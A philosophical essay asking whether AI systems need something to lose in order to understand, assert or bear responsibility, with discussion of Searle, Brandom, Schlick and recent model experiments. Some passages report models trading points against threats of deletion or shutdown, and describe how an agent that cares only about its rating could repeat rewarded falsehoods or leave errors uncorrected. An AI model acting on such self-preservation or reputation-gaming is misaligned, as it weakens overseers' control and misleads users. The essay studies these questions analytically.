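Later experimenters have often replaced the poison with a large meal. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another they filled up on a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Since they had filled up before both tests, general fullness can't explain the difference.

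An owner could run the same test on his purchasing agent. He would train it with debits, then let it learn from an unrelated message that the currency in its wallet had become worthless. If it immediately stopped getting signatures, it had been acting on the expected loss. If it carried on, it was acting from habit, because it accepted the rule, or for some other reason. The test can show that a system predicts a penalty and cares, in the behaviourist sense, about what it predicts, but not that it understands the penalty as a response to a breach, since the rats had broken no rule and their illness was not a punishment.

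Language-model agents can show something like a habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that moved around a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But a key that opened nothing also influenced its route. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

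### The Chinese room with electric shocks

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes listed as the reply and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't know what any of them means. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one without understanding Chinese.

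Suppose the man in the Chinese room gets an electric shock for every wrong answer. If the rulebook is perfect, he gets shocks only for careless copying, and he learns to copy carefully. If the rulebook has faults and he may correct it, he learns which strings of shapes lead to shocks, and after some years he may have improved it a great deal. In both cases, he learns from the shocks whether the examiner accepted his answers, but not what the questions are about or that a particular shape means "rice".

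Yet the man shows all four responses to the penalty. The shocks change what he does, and he can predict them. He knows that they are penalties for wrong answers, and he may even think the arrangement fair if the pay is good. He understands the punishment completely without understanding any Chinese. So even if a machine understood that it was being penalised, it might not understand the work it was being penalised for.

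A different kind of shock would teach him more. Suppose a certain shape lights up on the wall shortly before the floor becomes painfully hot. The man will soon treat the shape as a warning of heat, and so at least begin to learn what it means. Here the consequence comes from the thing the sign is about, whereas before it came from someone marking his answers. This is the best case for the view that a machine needs consequences to understand, but it is the connection between the sign and the heat that helps the man. A pleasantly warm floor would have taught him the same connection.

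The best-known reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, book and notes may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other system doesn't understand it.

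This dispute is still open, but the shocks would not produce understanding whichever side is right. If Searle is right, the man remains ignorant of Chinese however much the shocks hurt, and if his critics are right, a room with a good enough book understood Chinese before anyone added them. The shocks also hurt the man, whereas the critics' candidate for understanding is the room.

### Threats and tips in a prompt

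People have tried using threats and promises of reward to get better answers from language models. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested a social media post's claim that offering a model a tip improves its answers, using prompts with added lines that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000. In 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when threatened.

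Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested both beliefs that year in "Prompting Science Report 3", using questions from two difficult benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. Threats and tips generally made no significant difference to a model's overall score. A particular wording could raise or lower the score on a single question, but the effect was unpredictable. Their earlier "Prompting Science Report 1" (2025) similarly found that being polite to a model sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

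In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), incentives raised the small model Mistral 7B's ratings of its own motivation without improving its performance. With no incentive in the prompt, its average motivation rating before the task was 81.0 and its average performance score was 5.11. When the prompt threatened a loss of money, the rating rose to 89.2 and the answers became about 4% longer, but the performance score was 5.06, a difference that chance could easily explain. An offer of money raised the rating to 85.0, while performance fell slightly but significantly, to 5.01.

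These results are useful to people who write prompts, but they reveal little about understanding. An agent would ignore threats if it didn't understand them, if it knew the user couldn't carry them out, or if it was already doing its best. Even if the threats had worked, that wouldn't have settled whether the model understood them. Language models learn from human writing, in which people presumably take more care when something serious depends on the answer, and a model could reproduce that pattern without expecting anything to happen to it.

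### Points against pain

Other experiments put the penalty in conflict with a goal. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) told nine language models to maximise their points in a game where they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. One version of the prompt added that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, ranked from 1 to 10, and another that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Further versions gave the intensity in words, from "extremely mild" upwards. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model chose 3 every time.

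Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ took the points when the stated pain level was low and gave them up when it was high. In the curve fitted to these choices, each extra unit of pain multiplies the odds of taking the points by a fixed factor, which was 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that model took the points in 90% of runs, the odds would be 9 to 1. One more unit of pain would lower them to about 0.54 to 1, or 35% of runs, and a second unit would lower the share to about 3%. GPT-4o mini made a comparable switch only for pleasure, so four of the nine models made at least one such trade-off.

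Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain even when it was slight. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the prompt described the pain or pleasure as very intense. Command R+ gave up the points to avoid "extremely intense" pain, but took them again when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues suspect that the model had not registered that "excruciating" was meant to be worse. People do not make this mistake about pain they can feel.

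No model in the experiment suffered any penalty. The prompt mentioned a pain, the model printed a digit, and the run ended. Keeling and colleagues don't offer the game as a test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They think the results support the idea that some models have detailed representations of how strongly pain motivates, but leave open whether those representations motivate the models themselves or only help them imitate people. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) lists several other explanations, including crude rules triggered by the word "pain", a general readiness to follow instructions, and learned social conventions.

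The models only read about the pain, and this matters. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish states that a description induces in a machine from states that result from the outcomes of its own actions. They cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, who taught people to fear a face. Some people received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups showed the same fear when they could see the face consciously. When it appeared too briefly for that, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. A verbal warning can therefore produce the same visible response as a shock without having all the same effects. Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or induce comparable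 states in them. None ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text.

Threatening the model with something that could actually happen to it makes the game more realistic. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced the pain with deletion, shutdown, human oversight, restrictions on the model's capabilities or a cut in its computing power, and the pleasure with free time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points when the threat of deletion was 4 or lower on a scale of ten, and gave them up when it was 5 or higher. But of the 48 pairings of a model with an outcome, the researchers counted only five as showing coherent preferences, and they found no trade-off in 26.

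Their standard may be too strict. A pairing counts as coherent only if the model's choices never move in the wrong direction from one level of threat to the next, and with only 50 answers per level, chance can cause a small reversal. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of the restrictions on its capabilities, yet the researchers classed this as a weak trade-off. The 26 blanks are harder to explain this way. Claude 4.1 Opus, for example, avoided any risk of deletion but ignored the threat of shutdown, which doesn't look like a general concern for its own future.

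Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tested seven models without using threats. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes passages about pleasant states of mind from passages about unpleasant ones. The model then described two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. Berg and Kaiser had the model reprocess this text, with the wording unchanged each time, while they added the pleasant or unpleasant pattern to its activity only during the passages about one zone. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which zone it would continue in. Five of the seven models favoured a zone more strongly the more pleasant the added pattern had been.

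In another experiment, one of these models, OLMo-2-32B, had a tool that could cancel an unexplained "adjustment" to its internal activity. It used the tool in about 35% of rounds when the adjustment was strongly unpleasant, about 7% when it was random, and 4–5% when it was pleasant. In one conversation, it used the tool while writing that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

This is much better evidence than the points game that something inside a model works like an aversion, because the model had no word such as "pain" to react to. It is unclear whose aversion it is. When the text described visits by a woman called Maya instead of by the model, the hidden pattern affected the model's own choice just as much. It also affected the model's guess about where a man who had never been to either zone would go. The pattern seems to have marked the zone as good or bad for anybody, not for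 the model in particular.

### Whether understanding needs something to lose

Another view is that understanding requires having something at stake, and that a machine can't understand because nothing is at stake for it. John Haugeland gave the classic statement of this view in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), where he remarked that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He had ordinary stories in mind. To follow a story about a man who betrays his friend, a reader needs a sense of why guilt, self-respect or a ruined life matters, and Haugeland thought only a being that cares who it is could have that sense.

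Haugeland later widened the argument to thought about any object. A scientist who gets an impossible reading has to check the instrument, then her assumptions, and ultimately be prepared to give up a theory on which she has built her career. He argued that without this commitment to getting things right, her readings wouldn't be about anything.

Brian Cantwell Smith adopted this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representation of it. A car's navigation system that works from an outdated map may reckon correctly and still direct the driver into a river. The system has no means of recognizing the river as a reason to distrust the map.

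Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a more bodily kind of stake in "Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines" (2019). Living things die unless they keep their temperature, water and much else within narrow limits, and Man and Damasio suggested building robots with a similar task. Each robot would have a soft, vulnerable body full of sensors, and its overriding goal would be to keep itself intact. It could then judge everything else it met by the effect on its survival. They expected such machines to have equivalents of feelings and to cope better with changing surroundings.

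The owner of the agent with the wallet decides what a debit is for and can always top up the balance, but a tear in the robot's skin is bad for the robot whether or not anyone has made a rule about tears. The rat in the lever experiments is like the robot in this respect. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine argued that an animal learns what a food is worth to it largely by eating it, while the language models in the points game got the value of everything from the prompt.

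Bacteria keep themselves intact without understanding anything, so self-preservation is not enough for understanding. It also seems to be the wrong kind of stake for Haugeland and Smith, who want a machine to care about being right. An agent that cares only about its wallet cares about the verdict of whoever controls the wallet. If that person mistakenly rewards a false answer, the agent has good reason to repeat it, whereas someone who cared about the truth would object. Threatening the agent with a larger loss doesn't make it care about the truth, and may make the problem worse by making the verdict matter more.

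The few people who are born unable to feel pain test the claim that understanding requires a stake. They burn and cut themselves without noticing, and have to learn about injuries from other people or from seeing their wounds, whereas most children learn by being hurt. But they can understand what a burn is and why one should avoid it, so even understanding injuries doesn't require pain. This doesn't refute the more general claim, because people who feel no pain can be afraid, ashamed or bereaved, and so still have something at stake.

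A bored student is a harder case. She is reading Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you had a complete list of the primes, you could multiply them together and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list would leave a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. She sees why this works and why adding 2 would not, because 2 × 3 + 2 is 8, and the only prime factor of 8 is 2, which is already on the list. She has no interest in primes, no exam to pass and nothing to lose if Euclid was wrong, but it would be very odd to say that she doesn't understand the proof.

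Haugeland could reply that the student cares about many other things, and that by treating the failure with 8 *as* a failure she already shows a commitment to getting things right. But if caring is only this commitment, it involves no feelings and no possible loss, and a program that finds and repairs errors in its own proofs might qualify. If caring means more, he needs to explain why she must care about, say, her family to grasp a fact about remainders. Perhaps she would never have learned any mathematics if she had cared about nothing, but that would make caring a cause of her understanding rather than part of it.

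### Proofs without a stake

Mathematics also provides the most difficult machine case for the claim that understanding requires a stake. By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs in research mathematics, some of them in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. As far as anyone knows, the systems had no more to lose than the bored student. Someone who holds the claim must either say that the systems don't understand their proofs or identify something they have at stake.

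A checked proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not that its producer understood it. A program could in principle find a proof by trying every possible string of symbols, but blind search would almost never find a long one. A system that succeeds must therefore have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones. In a human mathematician, that ability would count as a large part of understanding the problem. The evidence of understanding would be stronger if the system could also identify which assumption the proof needs, or use the same idea on a different kind of problem.

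Some philosophers think no such evidence could be good enough. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one to another. On this view, skill in mathematics normally comes from intelligence but is not the same thing. He compares AI to stage magic. We know a conjuror's show isn't real magic, however impressive it is, because we know he uses sleight of hand. Likewise, Feser argues, we know a computer responds only to the physical properties of its symbols and never to their meaning, so more data or better algorithms can only make the simulation more convincing.

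Feser's comparison with sleight of hand assumes that computation cannot produce understanding, which is the point in dispute. We can rule out real magic because we know that sleight of hand cannot produce it. Nobody knows in the same way what produces understanding, and neurons, like computers, seem to respond only to the physical properties of whatever reaches them. Feser can accept this about neurons because he does not believe that the human intellect is purely material. A reader who thinks that brains produce understanding needs a different argument for denying it to computers. In any case, Feser's objection does not support those who want machines to bear consequences. If computation can never amount to a grasp of meaning, giving a computer its own money would not help it understand.

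The mathematical results support conclusions only about mathematics, where having a stake should matter least because a proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's interests. It would be less surprising if a system that had never had anything to lose failed to understand why a widow keeps her husband's coat. Haugeland's original point about stories could therefore be true even if his wider claim about all thought is false.

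### Whose goals they are

Man and Damasio complained that people who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals rarely ask "whose goals?" A common answer is that an AI system's goals are never its own, so nothing it does can go well or badly *for it*.

If an AI system's goals were not its own merely because they came from somebody else, the same would be true of many human goals. Nobody chooses to be hungry, and most people got many of their ambitions from their parents. A stronger reason for doubt is that a user can replace an AI agent's goal with a sentence. An agent that is selling shoes this morning will sell insurance this afternoon if its instructions change. A human salesman may do the same, but he has purposes of his own, such as paying his rent, that explain why he switches. The question is whether an AI system has any comparable purposes behind the goals in its prompt.

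Some evidence suggests that models have leanings that no prompt gave them. Berg and Kaiser found that hidden pleasant and unpleasant patterns had almost no influence on OLMo-2-32B's choices before its later training. The influence emerged mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses an experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. They could make the model choose a task it would otherwise turn down by strengthening this direction. But this worked in one model and not in a larger one, and suppressing the direction hardly changed the model's ordinary choices. These results, together with the blanks that Mikaelson and colleagues found, suggest scattered leanings more than a settled set of purposes.

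Goals might also be a system's own in the sense that it benefits when they are met, but the evidence for this is weaker. Researchers at Anthropic identified internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model uses the same ones for itself, for the user and for characters in a story. Williams thinks this counts against their being the model's own feelings, because portraying someone in pain is very different from being in pain. He also points out that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how the game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. A model could likewise represent its progress towards a goal without caring whether it reaches it.

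Better evidence would come from an agent that kept some aim across many unrelated tasks and gave up part of its assigned goal to protect that aim. It would also have to behave differently depending on whether the loss fell on it or on somebody else. The models that Berg and Kaiser tested on visits by Maya showed no consistent difference between the two cases.

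## Whether a speaker must be open to sanction

The idea that a machine needs something to lose may be more plausible for some intelligent acts than for understanding in general. One candidate is assertion, which means putting something forward as true, as a doctor does when she tells a patient that a lump is harmless. A parrot or an actor can produce the same sentence without asserting anything. Some philosophers hold that nothing can assert unless others can sanction it for its errors. On this view, a chatbot that no one can sanction can't assert anything, but it doesn't follow that sanctioning a chatbot would enable it to.

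### Why punishing mistakes doesn't define them

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats language as a practice governed by norms, standards that make some acts correct and others incorrect. Brandom raised the underlying question of how a community could have norms before anybody had stated one. Norms can't all be explicit rules, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If a second rule had to settle which, it would need a third, and so on. A norm also can't be just what people regularly do, because then nobody could regularly do wrong.

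Sanctions seem to let a community have a rule without anyone stating it. Brandom imagines a community whose members must show a leaf from a certain kind of tree before entering a certain hut, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. The beatings already distinguish what people may do from what they actually do.

A disposition to punish people by beating them is just another regularity in behaviour. Suppose villagers beat everyone who arrives empty-handed and admit people who carry a leaf from a certain tree, but at dusk they also admit people who carry a leaf from a similar tree. Their behaviour fits the norm "show the right leaf", which they sometimes fail to enforce. It fits equally well the norm "show something that looks like the right leaf", which they always enforce. If "incorrect" just meant "likely to lead to a beating", the villagers could never spare someone by mistake.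 To say that they made a mistake at dusk, we have to say that the visitor *deserved* a beating, and what people deserve is already a matter of norms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot's rewards depend on people who rate its answers, and these raters can penalize a correct answer. If they believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will mark the model down for denying it. Their marks change what the model says next time, even though its denial was correct.

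Brandom therefore distinguishes external sanctions from internal ones. A beating is external, because one can describe it without mentioning any norm. An internal sanction is a change in what someone is entitled or obliged to do. A villager who enters without a leaf might lose the right to attend the weekly festival. That penalty makes sense only where norms about festivals already exist, so internal sanctions cannot explain norms without presupposing others. Brandom accepts this and explains norms by other norms, all implicit in how people treat one another.

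Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this middle position does not escape the dilemma between rules and regularities, even as Brandom understands that dilemma. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that it does if sanctions are understood correctly. Brandom's negative point does not depend on who is right, because penalties alone, however many a system receives, don't settle what would have been correct.

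On Brandom's account of assertion, someone who asserts something commits herself to justifying it if challenged, and permits others to repeat it on her authority. If she cannot justify it, she loses her entitlement to the claim. The boy who cried wolf suffered a sanction of this kind when his cry no longer counted as a warning, even though nobody beat him.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems trained by human feedback can follow rules but cannot be governed by norms. One such norm forbids asserting anything without sufficient evidence, and no finite list of rules could spell it out for every context. But if Brandom's account in *Making It Explicit* is right, no list spells it out for people either. They learn it from example and correction, and a model trained on thousands of graded answers doesn't work from a list any more than they do. The argument must then rest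 on the paper's other claim, that such systems can only match statistical patterns.

### The credibility of a thermometer

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a speaker can assert only if it produces outputs whose function is to describe, and only if those it deals with can sanction it.

The first requirement excludes language models that have only learned to continue text. They are trained to produce likely continuations, so a model that repeats a popular error is working as trained if most writers repeat it too. Developers can then train a model to give answers that are correct or supported by its sources. Butlin and Viebahn allow that its outputs may then have the function of describing, but they think such a model still fails the second requirement.

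They divide the second requirement into three conditions, which Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out as follows:

1. Those who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because users can notice how often a chatbot is right and whether it contradicts itself. Some may meet the second, because human judgments of their credibility shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn concluded that Google's language model LaMDA and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow both fail the third condition. People can give such a system low ratings and feed them back to it, but it has no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for it. They suggest that to have interests, it would probably have to be conscious or care about some feature of itself or its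 surroundings.

To show why the third condition is needed, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, because people track its credibility and it responds. Yet it seems absurd to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button sanctions it. They infer that losing credibility must also matter to the speaker.

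That inference is hasty, because the thermometer lacks much more than interests. Williams and Bayne point out that it cannot defend or explain a reading, doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending, and has no real understanding of its output. Advanced chatbots can explain and defend what they say and switch between kinds of speech fairly well, and some evidence suggests that they have states resembling beliefs. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity in two LLaMA models that track whether a statement is true. They could make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting the activity along these patterns. Williams and Bayne think that if the thermometer had all these abilities, it would be less clear that it doesn't make assertions.

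Williams and Bayne propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how children learn to speak. A toddler who is asked what she did today answers "zoo!" She understands some of what she says, and she can learn from being told that the dinosaur in her picture book is a rhinoceros. But she isn't sensitive to her reputation in the way adults are, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. It would be strange to say either that she has told her parents nothing or that she has mastered assertion. They put chatbots in the same broad category, though with a different mix of strengths. Some chatbots meet two of the three conditions. Williams and Bayne take this as evidence of proto-assertion, whereas Butlin and Viebahn conclude that chatbots cannot assert.

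Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that nobody can promise or assert to some degree. On their view, meeting two conditions out of three doesn't make a partial speech act, just as someone who passes the eye test and the theory test but fails the road test does not have two thirds of a driving licence. The best reply to them is the toddler, because her abilities clearly grow by degrees and it is hard to name the day on which she began to assert. She is also a problem for Butlin and Viebahn. If she does assert, the third condition is too strong, and if she doesn't, much informative talk isn't assertion.

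The disagreement might be partly about the word "assertion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, Herman Cappelen denies that the word picks out any distinct type of act. If he is right, once we know which features of human speech chatbots share, there is no further fact about whether they assert. It would still matter whether anybody takes responsibility for what chatbots say.

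### Who is bound by what a chatbot said

If a neighbour tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she makes a commitment to you that this is true and that she has a reason for saying it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that chatbots seem to make such commitments, but that nobody is bound by them.

The usual view is that a machine's words commit someone else. Philip Nickel compared a talking machine with an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible. Löhr accepts this for simple cases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the apology. He then imagines a later Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home, with a manual warning that it will make mistakes for about a year. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, it agrees, and you come home to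 cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect. Amazon delivered the learning device it promised and could neither predict nor control this failure, so in Löhr's view the company doesn't have to answer to you for it, and the only remaining candidate is Alexa itself.

Williams and Bayne report another objection that Butlin and Viebahn make to treating chatbots as proxies. Someone who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and others can sanction her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot that composes its own answers is not much like a script reader, but to count as a spokesperson it would have to meet the conditions that the proxy account was meant to avoid.

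Löhr argues that we must either widen our notion of responsibility to include some chatbots, or say that they don't really speak and admit that we have no words for what they do. He finds the first option more attractive. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which surveys these debates, sides with those who hold that accountability cannot pass to machines.

The second option is more workable than Löhr suggests. People say that a clock "says" half past four without supposing that it owes them anything. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) offers a more developed vocabulary. It describes users as making believe that a chatbot's output has meaning, and as learning about the real world by doing so. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, but it still gives people who take the second option a way to talk about what chatbots produce.

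Unpredictability by itself does not release the company from responsibility either. A shop cannot predict everything a trainee will tell customers, but it can still take responsibility for what the trainee says. Amazon could do the same for Alexa, whatever is written in the manual about learning. Where no company does so, there may be a gap in responsibility, but even if somebody ought to answer for a statement, it does not follow that the chatbot can.

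### Sorry about the $130

In October 2024 a user opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an answer it gave a few days earlier was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and said that the user's trust was important to it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, use this exchange to argue that chatbots cannot apologise.

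They first compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features, including accepting responsibility, acknowledging the particular harm, and committing to reform and redress. Copilot's reply has few of them and resembles a bank's recorded apology for keeping a caller on hold. But Smith's list is an ideal that many genuine human apologies fall short of, so the comparison shows only that the reply carries little weight.

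Their stronger argument is that chatbots are the wrong kind of agent to apologise, because a speaker who apologises must have beliefs about itself and be able to decide to act differently. Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots have beliefs or intentions, which Williams and Bayne dispute. Regardless of who is right, many chatbots keep nothing once the user closes the window, so they are in no position to promise to do better. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when they did nothing wrong. Magnus and colleagues allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, but they think it still would not feel remorse or take responsibility.

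The chatbot's apology can't be empty only because the chatbot loses nothing by it. Suppose a penniless friend breaks your vase, and you forgive her at once and never mention it again. She has lost nothing, but her apology may be sincere, because she knows what she did and means to be more careful. If Microsoft had taken $130 from a wallet in Copilot's name and sent it to the user, the user would have had the money back, but Copilot would still have been apologising for an answer it could not identify.

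### The same mistake twice

Suppose a railway's chatbot tells Anna that her cheap ticket is valid on any train that day. The ticket is valid only on the 9:15, and an inspector fines her €80. Anna goes back to the chat and pastes in the ticket conditions. The chatbot agrees that it was wrong, apologises and promises to be more careful. Ten minutes later it tells Ben the same thing about his ticket.

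Anna now trusts the chatbot less, so somebody is keeping track of its credibility, but Ben knows nothing about it. The chatbot responded to the correction in Anna's chat, but none of that reached Ben's. If the railway collects complaints and retrains the model in the spring, Anna's complaint may eventually change it, much as pressing the button changes the thermometer. As for the third condition, Anna has lost €80 and the railway may have lost a customer, but the chatbot has lost nothing that anyone can identify. The promise to Anna was empty because nothing in the system could carry it over to the next conversation.

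The repetition doesn't prove that the chatbot never told Ben anything. A careless clerk may repeat an error at noon that a colleague corrected at nine, and she asserts it both times. A man with severe amnesia forgets every correction within minutes, but when he tells his doctor that he had eggs for breakfast, he makes an assertion that he can defend or withdraw while the conversation lasts. So assertion doesn't require lasting memory. Butlin and Viebahn can reply that the clerk and the patient both have interests that suffer when people stop believing them. If so, the chatbot can't make assertions because it lacks such interests, and its forgetting only makes it a bad adviser.

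Suppose that in 2026 the railway replaces the chatbot with an AI agent that remembers all its conversations. A public page shows how often its advice has proved correct, and passengers use the page to choose between this agent and its rivals. The first condition is met in full, since Ben can look up the agent's record before he trusts it. The second depends on how the agent uses its memory. It would have to act differently because people are tracking its record, for instance by checking the conditions of every ticket after its rating on tickets has fallen. The railway could test this by letting the agent learn that the page had closed, as experimenters tested rats by spoiling the food they had worked for.

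The third condition is harder to assess. Butlin and Viebahn would accept a system that cares about some feature of itself, and the agent steers towards a high rating. If steering is enough for caring, the agent qualifies, but so would the thermometer if an engineer programmed it to keep the number of button presses low. If caring requires something more, such as feelings, then a longer memory and a public score do not provide it.

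It is also unclear whose reputation is at stake. If the railway replaces the underlying model but keeps the name, the new model inherits the old one's rating, as a new editor inherits a newspaper's reputation. The rating then belongs to the name, and a lower rating harms whoever owns that name.

Even an agent that did care about its rating might not care whether Ben gets home. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that present-day chatbots lack this second kind of concern. Cooperative speakers have what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener is trying to achieve and to act on it. He argues that we owe such respect to those who show it to us, that we don't owe it to language models, and that they must therefore lack it. A critic could object that we can't know what we owe a model until we know whether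 it has the disposition. But his account does identify a weakness in reputation as a sanction. An agent that cares only about its rating has reason to avoid hard questions, and to leave an error uncorrected if no passenger is likely to report it.

Brandom cares most about whether a speaker can answer for what it has said. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) likewise includes answerability, responsiveness and keeping proper logs among the norms of accountability, alongside norms for choosing sanctions and remedies. The railway's new agent could meet some of these norms. When Anna corrects it, it could search its records for other passengers who received the same advice, write to them before they board, and show the railway which misread clause caused the error. A conscientious clerk would do much the same. The agent could do all this without having lost anything, though the railway would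 still have to pay Anna her €80.

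## Responsibility as openness to influence by sanctions

The railway can correct its new agent, and the agent then gives better advice. Some philosophers think being responsible is little more than being correctable in this way. For them, a responsible agent is one whose conduct sanctions can usefully change, so sanctions matter more in their theories than in any others.

### Punishing where it does some good

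The best-known version comes from Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who hoped to dissolve old philosophical problems by clarifying the language used to state them. In *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he addressed the worry that nobody is responsible for anything if the laws of nature determine everything we do. He thought this worry confused two kinds of law. A law against theft puts pressure on people who want to steal, but a law of nature only describes what happens. The laws of astronomy, for example, don't force the planets to orbit the sun. A person is excused if she is compelled to act, for example by a pistol at her chest, but an action can have causes without being compelled.

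Schlick rejected revenge as a ground for punishment because he found it barbaric to suppose that adding a second pain to the first could make anything good. He saw punishment as a means of education, which gives the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. Campbell (1951), in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, summarizes the resulting theory of responsibility as holding that a man is responsible for an act if reward and punishment can improve the motives that led to it. Campbell thinks this theory is false.

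For Schlick, asking who is responsible therefore means asking whom to punish. It doesn't matter who began the chain of causes, which might have been a great-grandparent with a vicious temper. Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will* that Schlick was looking for the person in whom the causes come together, "the one upon whom the motive must have acted". This accounts for some familiar excuses. If a robber forces a cashier to open the safe, we blame the robber because it is his conduct we need to change. We don't punish people with severe mental disorders because threats and promises would not change what they do.

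J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in "Free-Will, Praise and Blame" (1961). In his example, a schoolboy called Tommy has not done his homework. If Tommy is too stupid to do it, threatening him is pointless, but if he is lazy, a threat may get him to work. For Smart, that difference justifies holding the lazy boy responsible and not the stupid one, even if both boys' behaviour was determined long before they were born. He also distinguished blame from "dispraise", which is only a kind of grading. We can dispraise an apple for being sour, or Tommy for being stupid, without suggesting that either could help it. Smart thought that ordinary blame often carries a confused belief in a freedom outside the causal order, and that clear-headed people should give it up.

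### How an AI system would qualify

Suppose the agent with the digital wallet orders 400 chairs instead of 40 because it didn't check the quantity. Schlick's theory seems to make it responsible:

1. Someone or something is responsible for an act if nothing compelled it and sanctions can improve the motives behind the act.
2. Nobody forced the agent to skip the check. It skipped the check because it gives speed more weight than accuracy.
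3. If its developers feed debits for wrong orders back into its training, it will give accuracy more weight.
4. So the agent is responsible for the 400 chairs.

Schlick would not have been persuaded by the common objection that a machine can't be responsible because it only does what its programming and training make it do. He thought human acts have causes too, and that responsibility depends on this, because punishment could not guide choices that nothing determined. On his view, making an agent's choices more random would, if anything, make it less responsible.

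Whether the agent has motives is more doubtful. Schlick's "law of motivation" says that a person always chooses the most pleasant end in view. He thought this was true even of a child who gives her friend the larger piece of cake, because the thought of the friend's disappointment makes keeping it less pleasant. If motives are pleasant and unpleasant thoughts, an agent without feelings has none, and punishment has no motives to change. But Schlick's account of responsibility can do without this law. It requires only that something in the agent leads to the act and can be altered by sanctions, and a "want" in the behaviourist sense meets that requirement.

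The cashier's excuse may help the agent more. Suppose the agent's owner had told it to hurry and could slow it down with one more instruction. Putting pressure on the owner would then be the surest way to prevent another pile of chairs, so under Schlick's test the punishment should fall mainly on the owner. The agent becomes the obvious target only when nobody has that kind of control over it.

### Dogs, children and scapegoats

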